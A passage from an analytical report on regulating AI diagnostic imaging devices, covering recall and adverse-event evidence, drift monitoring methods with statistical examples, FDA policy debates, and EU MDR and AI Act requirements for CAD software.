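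One HeartFlow report does concern a missed diagnosis. In January 2019 a patient had a negative result, later developed serious chest pain, and had a CT scan that showed the first result was wrong. HeartFlow reported an injury, then traced the error to an analyst, not the software. Babic and colleagues treat this as an example of over-reporting, but FDA counts user error as a possible contribution to harm, so HeartFlow seems to have been right to file. The case was also easier to recognise than the missed lung tumour, because a later test contradicted a result HeartFlow itself had supplied.

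Two reports on a whole category of triage software could mean that the products rarely harm anyone, or that nobody notices or reports the harm, and both are partly true. The products make more than two errors, since Scaida alone missed 25 bleeds in its test. Most misses should do no harm if a radiologist still reads every scan. But when a miss does cause harm, people have the same reasons not to report it as in the tumour example. Doctors who find a triage product useless may also ignore its alerts, as Babic and colleagues point out, and nobody has to report that either.

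A large number of reports is also hard to interpret. Some of Dario's reports came from users' mistakes, such as using an expired test strip, and a careful maker may file more reports than a careless one. The database does not record how often people use a device, so nobody can calculate an error rate from it.

### What the recall records show

Recalls are a somewhat better guide to faults than adverse event reports, because someone has confirmed a problem and decided to act. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices with FDA's recall database in November 2024 and found 182 recalls of 60 devices (6.3%). It counted each pairing of a recall number and a device separately, so one fault in software shared by several products could add several recalls to the total.

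Of the 182 recalls, 79 (43%) came within 12 months of clearance, about double the share reported for all 510(k) devices. This is partly because some devices had been cleared too recently to have had a later recall. But the yearly risk does seem to fall after the first year. Allowing for different lengths of follow-up, the researchers estimated that about 3.4% of devices had a recall in their first year, another 3.1% over the next two years and 1.7% over the two years after that.

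Lee and colleagues attributed 109 of the recalls (60%) to diagnostic or measurement errors and 44 to delays or loss of function. Most of the rest involved physical or biochemical hazards, which suggests they were recalls of hardware or laboratory products.

*Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) examined the root causes recorded for 162 recalls of AI devices. Software design accounted for 42%, compared with 7% of recalls of 510(k) devices in general. The makers were still investigating another 23%. "Software design" could cover a model that misses small tumours or a program that attaches a result to the wrong patient, so the records do not show how many recalls were due to the AI itself.

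Ren and colleagues compared recalls with earlier warnings. Makers had recalled 43 (4.8%) of the 903 AI devices that Windecker and colleagues had audited, a median of 458 days after authorisation. Ren's team searched for these devices in MAUDE and in the safety notices that makers had issued in 18 European countries, and found nothing in either source for 22 of the 43. The search may have missed some matches because names differed, but it appears that outsiders had no warning from these public records for about half of the recalled devices.

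The evidence is weak for the study's conclusion that problems with how people used the devices most often triggered recalls. Twelve of the recalled devices had a report or notice coded as a usage problem, but the code describes the report or notice, not the reason for the recall. In Chen and colleagues' data, use error was the root cause of only two of 162 recalls.

### Whether missing evidence leads to recalls

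Ren and colleagues also compared recall rates according to whether the public documents included a clinical study.

| Clinical study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| Maker stated there was none | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Unclear | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

Devices without a clinical study were three times as likely to be recalled as devices with one. The two groups also differ in other ways, so this gap does not prove that clinical testing prevents recalls. It may well do so, because a maker that tests its product on patient data can find faults before customers do.

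Hardware could explain some of the gap in recall rates between devices with and without a reported clinical study. In the same data, makers had recalled 12.1% of devices that combine software with a machine and 2.1% of those that are software alone. A CT scanner can have a faulty motor or cable as well as faulty software. Makers of scanners may also be less likely to report a clinical study, because their AI often just sharpens the picture. If machines made up 40% of the devices without a study and 15% of those with one, recall rates of 12% for machines and 2% for software alone would give the first group a recall rate of 6% and the second 3.5%, even if studies had no effect on recalls.

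**Company type.** In Lee and colleagues' study, companies listed on the stock market made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls and 99% of the recalled units. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch products too early. The difference could also arise because listed companies tend to be larger, with more customers to find faults and more staff to handle complaints and file recalls.

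A device cleared in 2019 has had five more years in which to be recalled than one cleared in 2024. If summaries for older devices are also less likely to mention a study, the lack of a study will appear to cause recalls that are due to longer time on the market.

A fault that affects one scan in 50,000 will soon appear in a product that a thousand hospitals use, but may never appear in one that only ten use. Neither study had figures on how many scans each product had analysed.

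Both teams tried to adjust for some of these differences. Lee and colleagues adjusted for company type, medical specialty and whether the device was cleared before or after the start of 2020. The odds of a recall were still 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical testing (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). But they did not separate machines from pure software, and two broad periods are a crude measure of time on the market.

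Ren and colleagues did separate them, and they followed each device from its authorisation date. With these adjustments, most of the threefold gap disappeared, although they did not adjust for whether the company was listed. For a typical radiology device that includes hardware, with no earlier safety reports, the estimated risk of a recall within a year was 3.7% with a study, 4.9% without one and 5.4% if the documents were unclear. The recall rate in the unclear group was 1.39 times that of devices with a study, but the 95% interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are compatible with no difference. Ren and colleagues count this as a higher risk because they required only an 80% probability that the true ratio was above 1. Their statistical method is also designed to shrink weak effects towards zero, so the true effect could be larger than the estimate.

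So the lack of a published study is a reasonable warning sign for a hospital choosing between products, but neither paper shows that requiring more studies would reduce recalls. A better test would compare recalls for wrong results with recalls for other faults, such as loose cables. If clinical testing prevents recalls, devices without a study should have many more recalls for missed or false findings, but not for other faults. Lee and colleagues sorted the recalls by cause, but calculated the odds only for all recalls combined.

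## Detecting a loss of accuracy in use

A locked model always gives the same output for the same scan, but the scanners, patients and working habits around it change. These changes, called drift, can lower accuracy even when the software is unchanged. Adverse event reports are a poor way to detect the loss, so somebody has to measure how the software performs in ordinary use.

### What changes after installation

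Suppose a hospital installs the lung-nodule software from the earlier examples, then buys a new CT scanner or lowers the radiation dose. The new images may be noisier, or the scanner's processing may smooth the edges of faint nodules, so the software may miss more of them. *RAISE* (2023), a paper on the safety of radiology AI, calls this data drift and distinguishes it from phenotype drift, in which the disease itself starts to look different, and concept drift, in which diagnostic standards change. For example, if a new guideline told radiologists to ignore nodules under 6 mm, the software's marks on 5 mm nodules would become false positives, even though the images and the output had stayed the same.

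The patients can change when a hospital opens a clinic, takes over another hospital or starts getting referrals from different doctors. In the earlier example of software with 90% sensitivity and specificity, half the alarms were right when 10% of patients had the disease. If a new outpatient clinic lowers that share to 5%, only 32% of alarms will be right. The radiologists will probably feel that the software has got worse, even if its sensitivity and specificity haven't changed.

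Radiologists' behaviour changes too. The American College of Radiology (2025) reports, in its response to an FDA request for comment, that the number of alerts and overnight use affect how often radiologists override the software, because of fatigue and automation bias. If radiologists begin to dismiss alerts without looking, patients lose the benefit of the software even though its accuracy has not changed.

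Some losses are unrelated to the model. Hospital systems use exam codes and the names of image series to route scans to programs, and these names often change. If a renamed protocol stops 6% of scans from reaching software with 90% sensitivity, the software will catch only about 85% of the hospital's cases. Staff can find this fault within a day by comparing the number of scans sent with the number of results returned, which is one of the easiest checks available.

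### A measured gap between test and use

*Multi-Site Real-World Performance of Commercial AI for Pulmonary and Incidental Pulmonary Embolism* (2026) compares the performance of two commercial models in hospital use with the figures in their FDA submissions. One model is designed to detect pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, and the other to detect incidental clots, which appear on scans that doctors ordered for another reason.

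| | Sensitivity in FDA submission | Sensitivity in use | Specificity in FDA submission | Specificity in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulmonary embolism | 94.9% | 86.8% | 90.1% | 99.1% |
| Incidental embolism | 89.7% | 73.5% | 90.1% | 99.8% |

The first model missed about 13 clots in 100 instead of five. The second missed more than a quarter of incidental clots, compared with about a tenth in the maker's test.

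The study attributes the lower sensitivity to a regulatory route that clears models after tests under controlled conditions. That may be part of the explanation, but both models also raised far fewer false alarms than in their submissions, and a higher threshold would reduce both sensitivity and false alarms. A different mix of patients, or a different way of deciding which scans showed a clot, could also change both figures. The study cites a 2025 meta-analysis as confirmation that performance drops after deployment. In that analysis, however, sensitivity fell only from 91% to 89% on outside data. The larger drop was in specificity, from 94% to 88%, whereas specificity rose in the hospitals in this study.

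This comparison shows the danger of using the maker's figure as a baseline, although it does not show that either model got worse over time. A hospital that expected 94.9% and measured 86.8% might conclude that the software had become less accurate, when it could have performed at that level since installation.

To avoid this, a hospital needs its own starting figure for accuracy. The American College of Radiology describes institutions that spend three to six months establishing one. They run the software on cases with known answers, then try it on a limited number of current patients before releasing it to everyone. After each version update they have to assess it again and record the version, or a later change in accuracy will be impossible to interpret.

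### Why the truth comes late

A cancer that both the software and the radiologist miss may not be found until the next screening round. If a scanner upgrade in January lowers sensitivity, and interval cancers are counted for two years after each screen, the count for women screened that year won't be complete until almost three years after the upgrade. By then the maker may have replaced the software.

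Some errors are never discovered because the patient moves away or dies of something else. Software that produces a number can be even harder to check. A risk score can be checked only against what later happens to many patients, and the college notes that verifying some measurements by hand would take radiologists too much work in daily practice.

### Tracking the inputs

Hospitals can start with the data available on the day of the scan. Each image file has a header that records details such as the scanner and its settings. A program can compare this month's headers with those from the baseline period and raise an alarm if, say, the share of thin-slice scans drops from 80% to 40%. *CheXstray* (2022) combines such comparisons across several kinds of data to detect drift in real time.

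Input tracking can show that the inputs have changed, but not whether accuracy has. The software may do just as well on thicker slices. Input tracking also will not detect the effect of the new nodule guideline, because the guideline changes which marks are correct but does not change the images.

*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) proposes a test to run alongside the quality checks that physicists already do on CT scanners. The test systematically varies the scan settings and measures how a deployed lung-nodule detector responds. A hospital that knew the dose below which its software began to miss nodules would also know which changes in the scan headers deserve attention.

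### Tracking the share of scans flagged

The share of scans that the software flags is just as easy to count. It equals

sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence).

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Prevalence | Flags per 1,000 scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 90% | 90% | 10% | 180 |
| Sensitivity falls | 85% | 90% | 10% | 175 |
| Fewer patients have the disease | 90% | 90% | 9.4% | 175 |
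| Sensitivity and specificity both fall | 80% | 88.9% | 10% | 180 |

A hospital that sees its flags drop from 180 to 175 can't tell whether the software is missing more disease or slightly fewer patients have the disease. In the last row, the software misses twice as many patients as at baseline, but the number of flags is the same. Even if prevalence never changed, the hospital would need about 46,000 scans to detect the drop from 180 to 175.

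The method is much better at detecting a sudden failure. A department that reads 200 of these scans a day expects about 36 flags, with between 25 and 47 on most days. If a new scanner raises the number to 60, staff can notice the change the same evening.

### Comparing the output with radiologists' reports

A hospital needs a reference diagnosis to measure the software's accuracy. The one it always has is the radiologist's final report, which the American College of Radiology treats as the primary clinical reference standard. A program checks whether each report names the disease and compares the result with the software's output.

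Small errors in reading the reports can badly distort the result. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have the disease, the radiologists are right about all of them, and the diagnostic software has 90% sensitivity and specificity. If the program that reads the reports mistakes 2% of the 900 negative ones for positive, it counts 18 patients as having the disease when they don't, and the diagnostic software will have flagged only about two of them. The diagnostic software then appears to have found 92 of 118 cases, a sensitivity of 78%. The college wants experts to review the cases in which the report and the diagnostic software disagree, which would correct the error.

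If experts review only the cases where the software and the radiologist disagree, they can't find those that both missed. The two readings also aren't independent, since the radiologist has often seen the software's output before signing the report. The following example shows how this could affect 100 patients who have nodules, if radiologists accept every correct mark the software makes.

| | First year | Third year |
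|---|---|---|
| Nodules the software marks | 85 | 80 |
| Other nodules the radiologist finds | 10 | 9 |
| Nodules that nobody finds | 5 | 11 |
| Sensitivity measured against reports | 85 of 95 (89.5%) | 80 of 89 (89.9%) |
| True sensitivity | 85% | 80% |

By the third year, the radiologists have come to rely on the software. They find nine of the 20 nodules it misses, compared with ten of 15 earlier. The number of nodules that nobody finds has risen from five to 11, yet the monitoring figure has gone up slightly. False alarms can be hidden in the same way, because a radiologist who accepts a wrong mark writes a report that appears to confirm it.

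A hospital could prevent the software from influencing the radiologist's report by hiding its output for a random 5% of scans until the report is written. The FDA suggests something similar for reader studies. Hiding the output would work reasonably well for nodule detection, where a delay of a few minutes harms nobody. With triage software, hiding the alert could leave an urgent scan waiting in the queue.

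### Auditing a sample

In an audit, experts check a sample of patients against a reference standard that does not depend on the original report or the software's output.

Finding enough missed cases is difficult. A random sample of 1,000 screening mammograms contains about five cancers. Concentrating on unflagged scans is more efficient, since doctors usually follow up the flagged ones anyway. In the earlier example with 10% prevalence, the software leaves 820 of 1,000 scans unflagged, and ten of those patients have the disease. An audit of 500 unflagged scans would typically find six misses, or nine if sensitivity fell to 85%. Such a count typically varies by two or three by chance, so the audit could not reliably detect the fall. At five minutes a scan, it would take an expert about 42 hours.

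Audits are still worth doing because they can show what kinds of cases the software misses. For example, finding that it had missed six faint nodules on images from one scanner would be useful even if its overall sensitivity remained uncertain.

### How many cases it takes

The number of diseased cases needed to detect a fall in sensitivity from p₀ to p₁ is approximately

n = [1.96√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₀ − p₁)².

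The figure 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level, so the test would raise a false alarm 5% of the time if sensitivity had not changed. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, so the test would detect a real fall of this size 80% of the time.

| Fall in sensitivity | Diseased cases | Screening exams (5 cancers per 1,000) | Hospital scans (10% diseased) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% to 85% | 316 | 63,200 | 3,160 |
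| 90% to 80% | 86 | 17,200 | 860 |
| 90% to 60% | 12 | 2,400 | 120 |

The last row is rough, because the formula is less accurate for so few cases.

A clinic that screens 10,000 women a year sees about 50 cancers, so it would need more than six years to detect a fall in the software's sensitivity from 90% to 85%. In that time, the software would miss about 16 more cancers than it would have at 90%. This calculation assumes that the original sensitivity is known exactly. If the clinic had to estimate sensitivity from its own patients both before and after the fall, it would need about 686 cancers in each period, or about 27 years of screening in total.

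A hospital that scans 10,000 heads a year, with a bleed in one in ten, would find 316 bleeds in less than four months, and the reports would be ready within hours. So a single large hospital can monitor sensitivity for common emergencies, as long as its reports are accurate, but for cancer screening it can detect only a very large fall in sensitivity.

### Control charts

The formula is for a single test on a fixed date, but a hospital wants to know about a problem as soon as possible. A control chart plots sensitivity each month and raises an alarm when a point falls below a limit, usually three standard errors under the baseline. A standard error is the typical size of chance variation.

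Suppose a hospital confirms 50 diseased cases a month and the device's baseline sensitivity is 90%. The standard error is 4.2 percentage points, so a limit three standard errors below the baseline is about 77%. If sensitivity fell to 85%, any one month would have only a 6% chance of crossing that limit, and the alarm would take 16 months on average. A limit at two standard errors would shorten the average wait to about five months, but it would cause a false alarm about every three and a half years instead of every 26. The screening clinic sees 50 cancers a year, so its average waits would be 16 years and about five years.

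A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart is better at detecting small, lasting falls because it combines results from month to month. In a chart designed to detect a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 85%, each missed case adds ln(0.15/0.10), or 0.405, to a running score. Each detected case subtracts ln(0.90/0.85), or 0.057, but the score never drops below zero. While sensitivity is 90%, the score tends to fall back towards zero. At 85%, it rises by an average of 0.012 per case until it reaches the alarm level, so even this chart will usually need well over a hundred cases to detect the fall.

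A chart cannot correct a flaw in the measure it plots. In the nodule example, either kind of chart would have shown three years of steady performance because the comparison was contaminated.

### What a registry adds

Fifty clinics of the same size would together see 2,500 cancers a year. If they pooled their results, they would reach 316 cancers in about seven weeks, though each woman's final diagnosis would still take just as long to arrive.

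The American College of Radiology runs a registry of this kind, called Assess-AI. Software at each hospital removes identifying details, then sends the registry the AI's results and version, data from the radiologist's report, and information about the scan, but not the images. The registry compares each hospital's data with national figures for the same task, including results from competing products. It runs on a platform that 2,321 facilities were using in December 2025, but some used it for other purposes, so that number is the registry's possible reach, not its current size.

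Pooling can also hide a local failure. If one of the 50 clinics installs a scanner on which sensitivity is only 60%, the pooled figure falls from 90% to 89.4%. The clinic could detect its own fall from 90% to 60% after roughly three months of screening, once it had the final diagnoses. A registry therefore has to break down its results by site, scanner and software version. But if it tests 50 sites separately at the 5% level, it should expect two or three false alarms each time, which somebody has to investigate.

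The bigger weakness is that Assess-AI relies mainly on radiologists' reports. Adding hospitals makes the estimate more precise but doesn't reveal errors that the software and radiologists both make. The college plans to connect the registry to local electronic health records, which would add more clinical data. For cancer, biopsy results and later diagnoses would probably improve the registry more than another thousand hospitals.

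### What FDA asks for

FDA has no general rule requiring makers of AI devices to measure sensitivity after sale, though it can order studies of some devices. The existing special controls for radiology CAD software do not include routine monitoring, so Harrison.ai could offer it as something new in its petition.

In January 2025 FDA published draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life cycle. The draft covers monitoring after release because models may drift and become less accurate (MedTech Dive, 2026). Michelle Tarver, who directs FDA's device centre, said in 2026 that the centre was working through the comments and planned a final version. The guidance was still a draft on 2 October 2026, but it was among the centre's top priorities for fiscal 2027, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026). The final version will still only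 make recommendations.

In September 2025 FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in use. Its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) acknowledges that tests on stored data and fixed benchmarks provide a baseline but are not designed to predict how software will behave as conditions change. It asks which measures hospitals and makers use, what prompts further evaluation, and how they respond when performance drops. FDA preferred to hear about methods already in use at scale. Covington's *FDA Requests Public Comment on Real-World Evaluation of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) notes that most of FDA's earlier guidance on real-world evidence dealt with one-time studies, whereas the request emphasises continuous monitoring. FDA stressed that it was not proposing any policy.

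### Who should do the work, and who should pay

MedTech Dive found that the more than 100 responses were sharply divided. Manufacturers did not want new requirements, while hospitals and doctors wanted manufacturers to do the monitoring.

AdvaMed, a trade group for device makers, argued that the existing quality system rules already provide for surveillance after sale, and that duplicate requirements could harm safety and innovation. RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* reports that the Medical Device Manufacturers Association named the relevant clauses of ISO 13485, which cover feedback, complaints, faulty products and improvement. Olympus added that makers already collect device logs and complaints.

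These rules require makers to look for problems, but a maker could comply with them without ever knowing its product's sensitivity in use. Complaints are no better than adverse event reports at revealing a fall from 90% to 85%, and a device log contains the software's output but not the patient's diagnosis.

AdvaMed, the manufacturers' association, also suggested that locked models may carry lower risk and may not need monitoring after sale. This is one of the industry's weaker arguments, because locking only stops the model itself from changing. Accuracy can still fall because of new scanners, different patients or radiologists who have stopped checking. AdvaMed's argument that no single method suits every device is stronger, given how much the numbers differ between brain bleeds and breast cancer.

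In its *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025), the American Hospital Association supports monitoring but holds vendors responsible for the tools they sell. It asks FDA for standards that specify performance measures, thresholds for further checks and what vendors must tell users. It says that hospitals often can't see why a model produces a result, and that some rural hospitals have no staff for monitoring and have not deployed AI tools at all. The American College of Surgeons also wanted vendors to do the monitoring. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that by October 2026 provider groups were making the same case for generative AI devices.

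The association also suggested adding fields to FDA's adverse event reports for AI problems, such as a mismatch between the training data and the patients. This would make the reports more informative, but only when somebody had noticed a problem and filed a report. It also suggested letting makers who submit detailed monitoring plans get more uses cleared with fewer applications. FDA rejected a more far-reaching version of this proposal four months later, when it refused Harrison.ai's petition.

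Radiologists are in between. They want monitoring, and the American College of Radiology already promotes itself as the place to do it. The college asked FDA to count participation in a registry like Assess-AI towards makers' surveillance commitments. An audit takes an expert a week, and a practice earns nothing from it unless it is paid for checking AI. The American Medical Informatics Association's *Washington Download* (2025) also supports continuous monitoring and calls for institutions to share data.

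Some patients asked for different measures. Andrea Downing, president of the patient group the Light Collective, wanted FDA to consider extra appointments, delays and distress, which accuracy figures leave out. Dan Noyes, an AI strategist with a chronic illness, asked for openness about model updates and for patients to be told when AI is involved in their care.

The hospitals have the better argument, which is that makers should be responsible. A maker has customers at many sites, knows when it changed the software and is the only party that can fix it. But the confirmed diagnoses are in the hospitals' records, so a maker can't measure sensitivity unless its customers supply them. Hospitals would also probably bear some of the cost even if makers were responsible. The American Hospital Association itself notes that makers have often passed on FDA application fees through higher prices.

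### Whether FDA needs new powers

In 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that FDA identify the changes in law it needs to oversee AI devices and report them to Congress. Congress later gave FDA 90 days from the passage of its fiscal 2026 budget to assess its powers over performance and patient safety after deployment and report any changes it needed, according to the Congressional Research Service.

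Some of the pressure comes from industry. At a House hearing in September 2025, Andrew Ibrahim of Viz.ai, which makes stroke triage software, said he sympathised with an agency that has to evaluate technology it is "not really designed to evaluate right now" (Bloomberg Law's *Lawmakers Urged to Update FDA Authorities to Keep Up With AI* (2025)). In October 2026, Al-Faruque reported, a senator released draft legislation that would give FDA new powers to oversee AI. The Senate HELP Committee's *Patients and Families First*, a paper on FDA reform that deals mostly with drugs, is more cautious and calls for a focused, risk-based approach to AI.

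The FDA could probably do a good deal under current law. Special controls can include patient registries and surveillance after sale, so the agency could in principle require monitoring for a whole category of devices, such as triage software. It would need staff to review the results, and staff cuts in 2025 affected its experts in AI and digital health, although some have since returned.

The harder problem is that special controls apply to makers, but hospitals hold the diagnoses. For the products that Harrison.ai wanted to exempt, the American College of Radiology suggested in February 2026 that makers be allowed to sell only to sites contracted to take part in a national registry for as long as they used the device. Applying the same condition to all CAD software would produce far more data than voluntary participation. It could also stop small rural hospitals from buying the software,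 unless somebody paid for the staff and connections needed to take part.

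## Europe, the United Kingdom and East Asia

In the European Union, private organisations called notified bodies, rather than government agencies, review most AI diagnostic devices before sale. EU states designate these bodies, and the maker chooses and pays the one that assesses its device. If the notified body is satisfied, it issues a certificate, and the maker can put the CE mark on the product and sell it in every EU country. The Medical Device Regulation (EU MDR), which has applied since 26 May 2021, sets the requirements.

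### How a CAD product gets its CE mark

To sell its lung-nodule software in Europe, the company from the earlier examples would first write an intended purpose, a single statement covering roughly what US law splits into intended use and indications for use. It would not need a predicate, but it would have to show that its product meets the regulation's safety and performance requirements.

A device's intended purpose determines its risk class. The EU classes, from lowest to highest risk, are I, IIa, IIb and III, and they do not correspond to the US classes. Under Rule 11 of the EU MDR, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa. It moves up to class IIb if such a decision could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or lead to an operation, and to class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. All other software is in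 class I, except software that monitors the body's functions.

Read literally, Rule 11 would put much CAD software in class III, because a missed lung tumour can kill. The Medical Device Coordination Group, a committee of national authorities, interprets the rule less strictly in its guidance by also considering how much the decision depends on the software.

| Role of the software's output | Critical condition | Serious condition | Other condition |
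|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses or treats | III | IIb | IIa |
| Drives the clinician's next step | IIb | IIa | IIa |
| Informs the clinician | IIa | IIa | IIa |

Software that marks nodules for a radiologist to judge would probably be in class IIa or IIb. The committee's example of class III is software that diagnoses acute stroke from images so that doctors can decide on treatment. A manufacturer would have a good argument for a lower class if its product only moved suspected strokes up the queue.

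**Clinical evaluation.** The company then has to collect and assess the clinical evidence. For software, the committee divides this into three parts. First, the company must show that the output is linked to the disease, and for nodules and lung cancer it can cite published studies. Second, it must show that the software produces the output accurately, for example by finding 85% of nodules in a test set. Third, it must show that the output is useful when the intended users use the software with the intended patients.

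A company whose device is below class III does not automatically have to run a new clinical study. It can use stored scans or published papers. It can also use evidence about another product if it can show that the two are equivalent and has enough access to the other product's data. Equivalence has a narrower function here than in a 510(k), because it lets the company use that evidence but does not in itself permit a sale.

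The EU MDR requires a device to have a clinical benefit, which it defines to include outcomes related to diagnosis. A maker can therefore usually meet the requirement with accuracy data, without following patients to see whether they live longer, so the requirement is closer to the US test than it sounds.

**Notified body review.** The notified body audits the company's quality system and examines the technical documentation, which includes the clinical evaluation. It examines the documentation for every class III device. For most class IIb devices, it must examine the documentation for at least one representative device in each group of similar devices, and for class IIa, at least one in each broader category. If a company has only one product, the notified body will therefore examine that product's documentation. A company with ten similar products may get a certificate before the notified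 body has examined the documentation for all ten, although it has to sample more of them later.

This is a little like the exemption Harrison.ai wanted from the FDA, because an experienced maker can extend its range without a full review of each new product. But here a notified body keeps auditing the company, normally every year, and a certificate lasts at most five years.

The EU MDR requires makers to keep collecting clinical data on their devices after sale (post-market clinical follow-up) and to update the clinical evaluation with the results. Makers of class IIa devices must write a safety report at least every two years, and makers of class IIb and III devices every year. Makers must report most serious incidents within 15 days, and must also report statistically significant rises in less serious ones.

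On paper this requirement goes further than US law, which has no general rule that makers must study their AI devices after sale. But the regulation does not tell makers to measure sensitivity, or specify how precise the measurement must be. To detect a small fall in sensitivity, a maker would need hundreds of confirmed diagnoses and, as in the US, would depend on hospitals to provide them. A maker could instead submit a user survey and a literature search, and the value of the follow-up would then depend on whether its notified body accepts them.

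### Changes to a certified product

A maker must tell its notified body about planned substantial changes to its quality system or its range of devices. For class III devices, the notified body must also approve any change to the device that could affect safety, performance or the conditions of use. For lower classes, the maker's contract with the notified body typically determines which product changes the body must review before they are made.

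The Medical Device Coordination Group's most detailed advice on changes is for older products. Under the directives that the EU MDR replaced, makers could put much diagnostic software in class I and declare compliance without outside review. Software that the EU MDR places in a higher class can stay on the market until the end of 2028 if its maker met certain deadlines for moving to the new rules and has not significantly changed the software's design or intended purpose. The committee treats a changed algorithm or a new diagnostic feature as significant, but not a bug fix or a security patch.

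A CE mark on older software is therefore weaker evidence than one on a newly certified product. Makers who improve older software also risk losing the right to sell it under the old rules, which gives them a reason to leave a mediocre model unchanged.

The EU MDR has no formal equivalent of a US predetermined change control plan. A company can agree with its notified body in advance on how it will handle retraining, but no provision of the regulation entitles it to such an agreement.

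### Why European versions can claim more

Under the EU MDR, a maker can cover many findings with one intended purpose, one technical file and one notified body review, without having to fit them into a CAD category or find a predicate for them. The regulation also has nothing like the US special controls, which require makers of CADe and CADx software to show that readers perform better with the software.

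The authorised scope can also include work that no US category covers. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit received a class IIb CE mark for ChestLink, which reports chest X-rays without a radiologist when it finds no abnormality. All four US types of CAD software are intended for use where a clinician looks at every image.

The maker still needs evidence for each finding it claims. If it tests software for 100 findings on 10,000 chest X-rays, a finding that appears on one X-ray in 1,000 will have only about ten positive cases, too few to measure sensitivity precisely. FDA would probably want more cases. A notified body could also require more, or accept the ten together with published studies, and another notified body could decide differently.

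A longer list of findings in Europe therefore partly reflects a more flexible system and partly reflects thinner evidence for the rarer findings. A hospital would need separate results for each finding to tell which explanation applies to a particular product, and EU law does not require most manufacturers to publish them.

### What the public can see

The FDA publishes a summary of the evidence for nearly every device it clears. In the EU, only makers of class III and implantable devices have to publish a summary of safety and clinical performance. A CAD product in class IIa or IIb usually has no such summary, and the notified body's report is confidential.

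Eudamed, the EU's medical device database, is gradually making basic facts easier to find. Since 28 May 2026, manufacturers and notified bodies have had to use its sections on companies, devices and certificates. A hospital can use it to look up a product's risk class and notified body, but not how sensitive the product is on the hospital's type of scanner.

Journal articles supply some of the missing information. Van Leeuwen and colleagues (2021) looked for peer-reviewed studies of 100 CE-marked AI products for radiology and found none for 64 of them. Antonissen and colleagues (2025) repeated the search with 173 products and found at least one paper for about two thirds. Coverage has clearly improved, but a paper may concern an older version of the product or only a few of the findings on its label. If a company sells in both Europe and the United States, the American summary may be the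 best official account of its European product, even if it describes a narrower version.

### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act, a general EU law on artificial intelligence, has been in force since August 2024. According to RAPS, it addresses problems such as bias and lack of transparency, while the more specific EU MDR deals with clinical safety and performance.

An AI product is high-risk under the AI Act if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and device law requires an outside body to assess it. CAD software in class IIa or above meets both conditions, but most class I software doesn't need outside assessment. Whether the Act's high-risk duties also apply therefore depends largely on the software's class under Rule 11.

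For the nodule software, the AI Act's largest addition is its data requirements. Under the EU MDR, a notified body mainly judges how the finished product performs. The AI Act also requires the maker to show that its training, validation and test data are relevant and sufficiently representative, and to check them for biases. The software must keep logs, and its design must let people oversee it effectively. Hospitals also have duties, such as assigning competent staff to oversee the software, monitoring its operation and keeping the logs for at least six months.

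*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, confirms that notified bodies assess these requirements as part of the ordinary device review. It also applies several of the Act's own procedures to that review, allowing a notified body to get full access to the data sets where it needs them and to test the model itself if it is not satisfied with the maker's tests. Access to the data could matter more than any of the documentation rules, because a reviewer with the training and test sets can check for leakage directly.

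The amendments also help with subgroup testing by letting makers process sensitive personal data, such as patients' ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and other data would not suffice. Makers must restrict access to the data and delete it afterwards. Public summaries often lack results by ethnicity, and European makers will find it harder to cite privacy law as the reason.

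Hospitals and software companies that adapt a general AI system for diagnosis can become its legal provider, with all the duties of a maker. The original developer must then supply documentation, information about known failure modes and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A developer could put this restriction in its terms of use and leave the hospital without the information it needs.

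### When the duties begin

Under the European Union's amending regulation, the high-risk duties will apply to medical devices from 2 August 2028, a year later than Parliament and the Council originally planned. The regulation also sets several earlier and later dates that affect device makers.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2027 | Deadline for Commission guidelines on combining AI Act and device procedures |
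| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for Commission acts that remove duplicate duties |
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for guidance on monitoring plans after sale |
| 28 January 2028 | Deadline for existing device notified bodies to apply for designation under the AI Act |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties apply to medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

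The law firm Taylor Wessing explains that these fixed dates replaced the conditional trigger the Commission originally proposed, and that lawmakers accepted that the necessary standards and assessment bodies were not ready. A maker that follows an official harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the law. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still developing the rest.

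Notified bodies may also be in short supply. Each one has to apply for the codes covering the types of AI it wants to assess. For the nodule software, it would need the codes for medical devices and for AI that processes images, while a product that drafts radiology reports with a language model would require the code for generative AI. Existing device bodies have until the end of January 2028 to apply, only six months before the duties begin. If many apply late, makers could face a queue just when they need to comply.

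If a maker has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before 2 August 2028, it can keep selling that model without meeting the high-risk duties until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed, but it is unclear whether every public hospital counts as a public authority.

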